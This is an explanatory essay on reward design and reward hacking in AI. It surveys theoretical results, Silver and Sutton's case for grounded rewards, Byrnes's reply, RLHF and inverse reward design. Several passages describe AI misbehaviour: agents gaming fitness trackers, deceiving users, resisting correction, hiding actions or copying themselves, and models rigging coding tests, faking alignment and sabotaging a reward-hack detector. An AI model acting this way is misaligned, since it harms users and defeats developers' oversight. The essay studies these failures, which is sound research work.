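Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Across all policies in a finite world, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If neither condition holds, some small change in behaviour will raise one reward's sum and lower the other's.

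This result holds even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but a designer who can't state the true reward has no obvious way to identify one.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise proxy reward and lower true reward, even if training never makes that change. The definition also covers harmless disagreements between the two rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward by solving climate change, but designers need not worry that training will miss this opportunity.

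*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient definition of reward hacking, which requires the optimised policy to be worse than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions can't be hacked in this sense. So it may be possible to improve on a known starting point with a simpler reward, even though perfect agreement is almost impossible. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

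### Can a flawed objective lead to catastrophe?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't tell us how much harm a hackable proxy can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe. Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment:

- The designer has a true reward, r*, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1.
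- The agent receives a proxy, r̂, that somebody fixed before the agent learned about its environment.
- The agent then learns everything about how its actions affect outcomes, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The rewards in this model are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They also leave the agent free to use methods the designer never considered.

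The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there. The second, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. The paper is about situations where V̄ is far below V₀, which can be the case because such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between these baselines.

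The main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, the designer's favourite outcome will probably be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many acceptable alternatives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the second baseline. D grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches 0.

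The theorem has two strong assumptions. The designer's values must be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. Under the second assumption, an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other outcome, however similar.

Suppose p is one in a billion, V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million. D is then about 9 bits, and the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or roughly 1.1 gigabytes. That is a lot to write by hand, but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's proxy might need millions or billions of terabytes, since describing just one outcome in full could take terabytes. But if one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes only about 20 bits. Their estimate therefore holds only if safe outcomes are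 extremely rare.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem partly relaxes it by letting all outcomes in a known group share the same reward. The result then depends on how attainable each group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups may be no easier to attain than single outcomes, if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments. This seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always bring about some version of "the power grid keeps running as it does now" by leaving the grid alone, which would put p close to 1.

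Even so, the model illustrates how competence can make a flawed reward more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. An agent making random changes to the code would be unlikely to find this change.

A third theorem, about limits on capability, considers an agent that trades off proxy reward against staying close to the best uninformed policies, with a number λ controlling how hard it pursues the proxy. If there is a chance that some of those policies are really better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and λ does better than V₀. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't provide a way to find that combination.

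Engineers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version or by stopping training early. Both methods also reduce what the model can achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, but their theorems cover only proxies that are fixed in advance.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is another response to the same problem. The robot infers which objectives would make the reward its designers wrote a sensible choice for the training setting, and acts cautiously wherever those objectives differ.

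In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt and not grass. She never considers lava. The robot gives each possible objective w, a list of weights for different types of terrain, a probability:

P(w | written reward, training map) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. The vector φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot would cross, on average, if it followed the written reward on the training map, so w·φ̃ measures how well that behaviour serves objective w. The number β reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have served the same objective.

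Suppose two objectives give the same weights to grass, dirt and the target, but one gives lava a weight of +10 and the other −10. The training map has no lava, so lava contributes nothing to φ̃ or to Z(w). If the two objectives were equally likely to begin with, they remain so, and the robot can't tell whether Alice would want it to seek lava or avoid it.

Averaging the possible objectives would give lava a weight of 0, and the robot might drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample many objectives and choose the path whose worst score is highest. They found that this worked best when the robot compared each path with the mixture of terrain it would have met in training, because the worst score depends on which baseline counts as zero.

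The method was tested on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava, but its written reward gave no reliable guidance about it. In another, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to a second. A robot that followed its reward literally could drive into the lava. The cautious robot avoided it and, in the second version, headed for the place both sensors identified as the target.

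In a harder version, the robot saw each square as a list of 50 numbers, with nothing to indicate lava. It still avoided lava when the written reward used those numbers directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to base its inference on behaviour planned over the labels, which made it harder to find a reward that matched that behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about that reward.

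Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also requires the robot to solve many planning problems, and it can't work well if the true objective isn't among the candidates. The experiments used only weighted sums as rewards, and no human designers took part. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) later had people write a separate reward for each of several environments and combined these into a distribution over possible true rewards.

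The method also assumes that designers make fairly random mistakes and usually get the training setting right. Booth and colleagues think their findings support treating written rewards as evidence, since their experts didn't describe the task exactly. But many of those experts made the same kind of mistake, and more than half wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in the world they were designing for. A robot that trusted such a reward in familiar settings would be confident in the same settings where the designer had made the error.

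## Can measured events and automatic checks serve as reward?

Designers who can't describe good behaviour in advance can sometimes measure its results. The maker of a fitness app may not know which training plan suits a particular user, but a watch can record whether her resting heart rate falls. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI agents should get their reward from such measurements. Developers of language models already use a narrower version of the idea, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code and the model gets a reward if the result is right.

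### Judging an action before or after its results

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, which they consider the usual source of reward for language models. An expert judges the agent's proposed recipe, treatment or experiment before anyone has tried it, so the reward depends on what the expert already believes. Silver and Sutton think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

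AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. If a grandmaster had rated each of its moves before seeing the rest of the game, a sacrifice that looked unsound would have earned a low rating even if it won the game thirty moves later. The program would have learned to avoid it. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about science. An agent that learned to match expert answers might have explained physical events in theistic terms 1,000 years ago and in Newtonian terms 300 years ago. People moved beyond each view by running experiments and looking at the results.

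A grounded reward measures the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could come from heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor's from exam results; and a climate agent's from carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other candidates, including profit, likes, hunger and energy consumption. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, as when someone eats a cake and says it was tasty. A pastry chef's approval of the recipe isn't grounded, because it only predicts how the cake will turn out.

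The argument is strongest where results arrive quickly and clearly follow from what the agent did. Carbon dioxide levels, by contrast, depend on billions of people. If an agent persuaded one factory to halve its emissions, its reward would hardly change, and a forest fire the same week could make the net change negative. Exam results arrive only after months of lessons. The agent can learn a value function to predict them, but it needs experience of many exams to predict them well.

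Waiting for results can also be dangerous. A doctor can reject a proposed drug dose before anybody takes it, while a measured reward penalizes the dose only after it has made a patient ill. An expert who holds back an agent's best ideas may also be stopping its worst ones, so a designer who removes the expert's judgement from the reward may want to keep it elsewhere, for example as a veto.

### A reward that changes with the user's goal

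Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to each user, because a single measured signal wouldn't let users direct an agent to whatever they want. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as one number. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or return her exam results if she asks for help with Spanish. Her feedback on how satisfied she is also adjusts the network.

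They call this bi-level optimisation and describe it only in words. One way to write the two levels is:

Lower level: π_θ = argmax over π of 𝔼[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ = R_θ(xₜ, g)

Upper level: θ* = argmax over θ of 𝔼[U(π_θ)]

Here xₜ stands for the measurements at step t, g for what the user has asked for, and R_θ for the network, with adjustable weights θ, that turns them into reward. The policy π_θ earns the most reward under those weights, and U is the user's satisfaction with its behaviour. The agent changes its behaviour to suit the reward at the lower level, and the user's feedback changes the reward at the upper level. A real system would have to alternate between the two, because it could not fully retrain the agent after every piece of feedback. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data will direct a large amount of learning in this way.

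Suppose the network now computes the following daily reward for fitness. The weights are invented, and the formula leaves out heart rate for simplicity.

r = 0.3 × (thousands of steps) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep)

A day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep earns 2.4 + 3.5 = 5.9 points. If someone ties the tracker to a dog that runs an extra 10,000 steps, the reward rises by 3 points, more than the 2.5 points that five extra hours of sleep would earn. An agent that can only send messages can't tie the tracker to a dog itself, but it could suggest the idea to a user whose insurer gives discounts for exercise. She might be delighted, and her feedback at the upper level would then support the trick.

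If she does object, the system needs a rule for turning her complaint into new weights. A simple one would be:

new weight = old weight + α × (estimated change in U per unit of weight)

Suppose the complaint leads the system to estimate that her satisfaction falls by 2 for each unit of weight on steps. With α at 0.1, that weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1. With α at 0.01, it drops only to 0.28, and the dog still earns 2.8 points a day. A large α corrects mistakes faster, but it also means that feedback given in one bad mood can undo months of useful feedback.

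Even the larger correction doesn't solve the problem. At a weight of 0.1, the dog still earns 1 point for its 10,000 steps, and so does the user if she walks them herself. The tracker sends the same number in both cases, so no weight on steps can reward her walk without also rewarding the dog's. The network could do better with a measurement that differs between the two. If she wore a chest strap, for instance, the network might learn to count steps only when her pulse rises, but somebody would have to think of the strap and connect it.

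People shape this reward at several points, which is easy to overlook because the data comes from a watch. The user chose the goal, and the watch's manufacturer decided which movements count as steps. Whoever built the reward network chose which signals it receives and how it learned its first weights, and so is indirectly responsible for the 0.3 and the 0.5, even if nobody entered them by hand. The builder also chose α, what form a complaint can take, and whose complaints count. The tracker's step count is a fact about the world, but designers specify its role in the reward, and the user becomes a kind of second designer once her feedback starts to change that role.

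Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could instead be viewed as the agent's one overall reward. The mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps would then be an intrinsic reward that the agent constructs to help it earn good feedback. The two views lead to different failures.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents with what people want, replied in April 2025 in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that agents of this type could become extremely capable, but he doesn't think Silver and Sutton have a workable plan for steering them.

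He begins with specification gaming, his term for reward hacking. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish might first acquire as much money as possible in case it needs tutors or research laboratories, or it might bribe whoever runs the exam. Penalising signs of distress wouldn't rule out such behaviour, because the agent could alter or coerce people so that they showed fewer of them.

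Most of this is far beyond any current fitness app, and Byrnes accepts that trial and error handles ordinary cases well enough. Developers who don't like what an agent does can switch it off, change its reward or training environment, and try again. He expects this process to keep working for quite a while and to produce profitable products. But he argues that it fails once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention and work around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide its actions or copy itself somewhere the developers couldn't reach.

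Under the fitness reward, an agent could score more by hiding what it does. The dog adds 3 points a day, so the agent gains 30 points if the user finds out and takes back the tracker after ten days, and 1,095 if she doesn't find out for a year. The formula subtracts no points for deceiving her. This matters only if the agent can deceive her and plans to maximise the reward, and training on that reward doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way. Byrnes also worries that developers who see failed attempts at deception would probably train away the visible signs and congratulate themselves on having solved the problem.

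Byrnes reads the two-level scheme as a small reinforcement learning system inside the reward function of a large one. The user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and the small system then sets the coefficients on, say, a hundred measurements. He says the description is vague and he may have misunderstood it. But he argues that if every possible setting gives a reward that leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among the settings can't help. In the footnote's version, the agent's overall reward is the user's feedback, so the agent could gain by forcing her to give good feedback.

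The weak point in this argument is the word "every", which Byrnes supports with a handful of examples. A neural network can combine a hundred signals in many ways besides multiplying each by a coefficient, and for an agent that can only send messages, some of those combinations would surely produce a decent fitness coach. His claim becomes more plausible as the agent gains new powers, because each one may give it another way to change the measurements without making anyone healthier. The earlier result that almost any simplified reward is hackable in principle partly supports him, though it doesn't show how bad the outcome would be. To answer him, Silver and Sutton would need a reason to expect the reward network to keep up with the agent, and their essay doesn't give one.

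The two versions of the scheme also differ in whether the agent has a reason to resist correction. An agent that pursues the current mixture of signals does, because an agent with new weights would do less of what the current ones reward. An agent that pursues the user's feedback, as in the footnote's version, does not, and would change the weights itself if that made her happier. But it would have a stronger reason to manipulate her, so the designer would worry less about the tracker and more about manipulation of the user.

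According to Byrnes, asking only for better fitness over the next hour might remove an agent's motive to seize resources, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He notes that other DeepMind researchers, who were studying a technique called MONA, treated effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, whereas Silver and Sutton want agents to find them. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, perhaps one modelled on whatever in the human brain makes kindness rewarding for its own sake, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

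### Silver and Sutton on safety

Silver and Sutton concede that agents which act on their own for long periods will leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also expect continual learning to make agents safer in some ways. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was causing distress and change it, or adjust to a pandemic or a broken machine, while a fixed system might fail to do so.

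Their main hope is that people can correct a bad reward gradually. For example, signs of human concern could modify the paperclip maximiser's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. As with people, they write, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver was similarly cautious in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, where he described a system that would change its mixture of signals as soon as people became distressed. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

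The comparison with people is reasonable for an agent no more powerful than an employee. If a company pays its sales staff by the number of contracts and finds that someone has been signing up fictitious customers, it can dismiss that person and change the scheme. This works because the damage shows up while it is still small and the employee can't stop the company from acting. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume the same about a much more capable agent. Byrnes challenges that assumption with his argument about planning, and the two sides can disagree about this even if they agree about nearly every system in use today.

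Silver and Sutton also suggest that physical delays may slow AI's self-improvement, since drug trials can't finish overnight even when AI helps design the drug. That seems right for drugs, but when consequences are slow to appear, mistakes also take longer to correct. If a diet lowers someone's heart rate within a month and damages her kidneys after five years, the measured reward will favour the diet for five years. Delays also slow progress much less in software, where an agent can run its tests in seconds.

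Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Silver has since left DeepMind and started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write for the investment firm Sequoia that the company will use no human data and that its agent will learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it." Neither they nor Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, says what the agent's reward will be or how the company plans to keep it safe. Kahn writes that the person training the model establishes the reward, but he quotes nothing from the company about this. The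 company confirmed six senior hires to him in September and declined to comment further.

### Rewards from an answer key

Fitness is hard to measure without leaving loopholes. The answer to a sum is much easier to check, and developers can train a language model on millions of problems whose answers they already have. A reward based on this kind of automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Silver and Sutton mention DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as an early success of learning from self-generated data.

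DeepSeek's paper on the model describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from people at that stage. Training went roughly as follows:

1. The model received a problem and wrote several solutions, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For coding problems, a compiler ran the model's code on a set of tests.
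3. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers, so that a program could separate it from the answer.
4. The learning algorithm made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The comparison in the last step uses a score called the advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

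Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore have to pick problems that the model can solve some of the time.

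During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. DeepSeek avoided using a learned model to judge the reasoning, partly because it feared that R1-Zero would learn to exploit the judge.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, which the answer check didn't measure. DeepSeek wanted readers to be able to follow the reasoning, so for the full version of R1 it added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced accuracy. It also used reward models based on human preferences to train R1 to be helpful and harmless in general conversation, where it had no simple rule to apply.

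### What a proof checker can and can't establish

Formal mathematics allows the strictest checks. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a computer language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a persuasive argument with a gap gets no reward. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people. By Silver and Sutton's account, it then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

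A proof checker verifies a proof of the formal statement it is given, so someone has to make sure that statement is the one the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a theorem about differences may write a different theorem, which could be false or trivially easy to prove. If it is easy, an agent can earn its reward with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For AlphaProof's attempt at the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand.

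Other checks leave more open:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an answer key | The final answer matches | Whether the reasoning was sound or the model guessed |
| Software tests | The code gives the right output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security and readability |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the theorem someone meant |
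| Step counter | The tracker moved in a certain way | Who was wearing it, and whether anyone got fitter |

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that sorts lists of numbers, and tests the function on (3, 1, 2), (5, 4) and (9). A function that stores the three correct outputs and looks them up will pass every test but fail on (2, 1). The developer could add a thousand more tests, or generate new ones at random each time so that the model can't memorise them. Either change would make cheating harder, but the tests still wouldn't completely describe sorting, let alone good code. The test results come from outside the model, but how much they cover depends on the person who wrote the tests.

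Code that a model writes runs on the same computer as the tests that check it unless the developer separates the two. The textbook condition that an agent can't set its own reward therefore holds only as well as the developer enforces it.

### Passing the test without doing the work

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on coding tests. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. Then they trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because they knew the tasks were vulnerable to cheating.

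The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problems. At about the same point in training, its behaviour in unrelated situations got worse, although nobody had rewarded it for that. It cooperated with malicious users, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about different ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

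Further training on ordinary conversations made the model well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. The correction worked best in the kind of setting where the researchers had applied it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on correcting errors as they appear. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away.

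The tests rewarded the same tricks with and without that instruction, yet the resulting models behaved very differently elsewhere. So knowing where the reward came from and exactly what it rewarded wouldn't have been enough to predict how the model would behave. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks where it would work. It does show that a flaw in a software test used for reward can affect a model's behavior well beyond the code it writes.

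Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust, but choosing between them means deciding what the score should measure. METR was testing a finished model, but a developer who used a similar scorer as a reward, with no separate check for cheating, would be rewarding cheating as success during training.

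Byrnes was fairly relaxed about this problem in April 2025. When a reader commenting on his essay asked about the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model of the time, he replied that it was probably a minor fault in the training setup. He expected the big companies to correct it very soon without new ideas, because a model can learn that flagrant cheating is bad in the same way that it learns which answers are right. His warnings were about future agents that would rely much more on reinforcement learning. Fourteen months later, a newer OpenAI model still cheated so often that its time horizon was almost impossible to state.

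## Can a reward be learned from what people choose and say?

A software test can't check whether a robot has scrambled an egg well, and it is hard to write a reward for good eggs in terms of what the robot's sensors measure. But most people can tell whether an egg is scrambled well. Reward learning uses this ability by having people judge or demonstrate behaviour, then having a program infer a reward function that would explain their choices. The designer no longer has to write the reward, but must decide how to turn people's choices into numbers.

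### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on video games and simulated robots without showing them the score. Their agents needed far too much experience for a person to rate all of it. The researchers therefore asked people about less than 1% of it and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the rest. The procedure was a loop:

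1. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. She could also call them equally good or impossible to compare.
2. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.
3. A standard learning algorithm changed the agent's policy to earn more of the predicted reward, which produced new behaviour to compare.

The judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback, even though there was no obvious way to write a reward for it.

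Step 2 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A is the total predicted reward for clip A. If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B has 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 73%, because it depends only on the difference between them, much as it does with chess ratings. During fitting, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

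The missing constant is harmless when a chatbot writes one response to each prompt, since every response gains the same amount. It matters when an agent can affect how long a task lasts. If the reward is −1 per step, the agent does best to finish quickly. If 5 is added to every step, the agent gets 4 per step and does best to keep going. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both rewards equally well. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero, a reasonable convention that they chose themselves rather than learned from the contractors' comparisons.

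They also had to allow for mistakes, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives a 99.995% chance that a person picks the better clip. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers that chance to 95%.

Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of written responses. If three-quarters of the raters prefer response A, the formula gives A an advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1. The advantage is the same whether every rater wavers between the two responses or a quarter firmly believe A is wrong.

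### Watching people instead of asking them

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, is the problem of working out, from a record of someone's behaviour, what reward she was maximising. It seems to offer a simple plan for a household robot, which would watch its owner, infer her reward and adopt it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this plan. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the standard method assumes she acts as efficiently as she would with no robot there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what happens if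 the pot stays on the heat.

Their alternative is the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and treats her actions as evidence. (Inverse reward design does something similar with a reward function that a designer has written.)

In one of their examples, θ measures how much a woman cares about paperclips compared with staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.06, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely would conclude that θ was above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips.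 The total value would be 92 × 0.53, or about 48.8. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of her own turn by 0.06 but raises the total by about 2.2.

So the best demonstration isn't always the most efficient one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for assistance games in general. They also show that the best joint strategy can depend on just the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. That makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it can still be very hard.

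The robot's uncertainty is useful because it gives the robot a reason to ask questions. But somebody has to choose the probabilities the robot starts with, and if they give the person's real reward a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that both players know the starting probabilities, so each can work out what the robot believes, but the buyer of a household robot is unlikely to know them.

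### The woman who hates everything she chooses

Any inference from behaviour to preferences needs a theory of how people get from one to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent that theory by a planner, p, which takes a reward R and returns a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does for any reward what p would do for its negative. Two minus signs cancel:

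(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A perfectly rational woman who loves coffee and a perfectly anti-rational woman who hates it, and always picks whatever she likes least, both make coffee every morning. If all their other preferences are opposite too, they behave the same way in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching for longer. This is worse than the ordinary ambiguity between reward functions, which an observer can reduce by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

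There are other explanations of the coffee:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Coffee, among many other things | Fairly well, with human lapses |
| Reversed | The opposite of all that | Fairly badly, with the lapses reversed |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does at each moment | By taking the largest immediate reward |

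Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Reversing the sensible explanation adds only a couple of minus signs to its program, and the indifferent and greedy explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour.

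The sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to say how irrational she is in each situation. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the size of each effect. This last part of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples like this and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

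Researchers work around this result by making assumptions that they can't derive from behaviour alone. The most common is noisy rationality, under which people choose an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. The Bradley-Terry model is the version for two options, so learning a reward from people's comparisons of clips still depends on such an assumption. If we flip the sign of every reward and assume that people tend to pick the worse clip, the model fits their answers equally well.

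The assumption of noisy rationality can fail when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer the biases and preferences together. Others start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a person's systematic errors.

A reward might also be inferred from how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below half, she wants to flatter him. This inference works only if we know what the parts of the procedure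 represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

Designers of a kitchen robot would not seriously consider the reversed explanation, that its owner hates everything she chooses, but more ordinary ambiguities cause practical problems. Suppose she orders a takeaway on nine evenings out of ten. If the robot assumes she is noisily rational, it infers that her reward for a takeaway is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than for cooking. If it also accounts for tiredness, it might infer that she would much rather cook. Both explanations fit her choices, and a robot that picks the wrong one will either annoy her or fail to help.

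### What happens when a policy searches for high scores

Even with the right assumptions, a reward model is trained on only a limited number of comparisons, and the policy is then trained towards whatever that model scores most highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

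One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far any method had moved the policy from its starting point. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

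Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. At 60,000 answers it falls to 1.16, while the smaller model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

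Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving far from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early.

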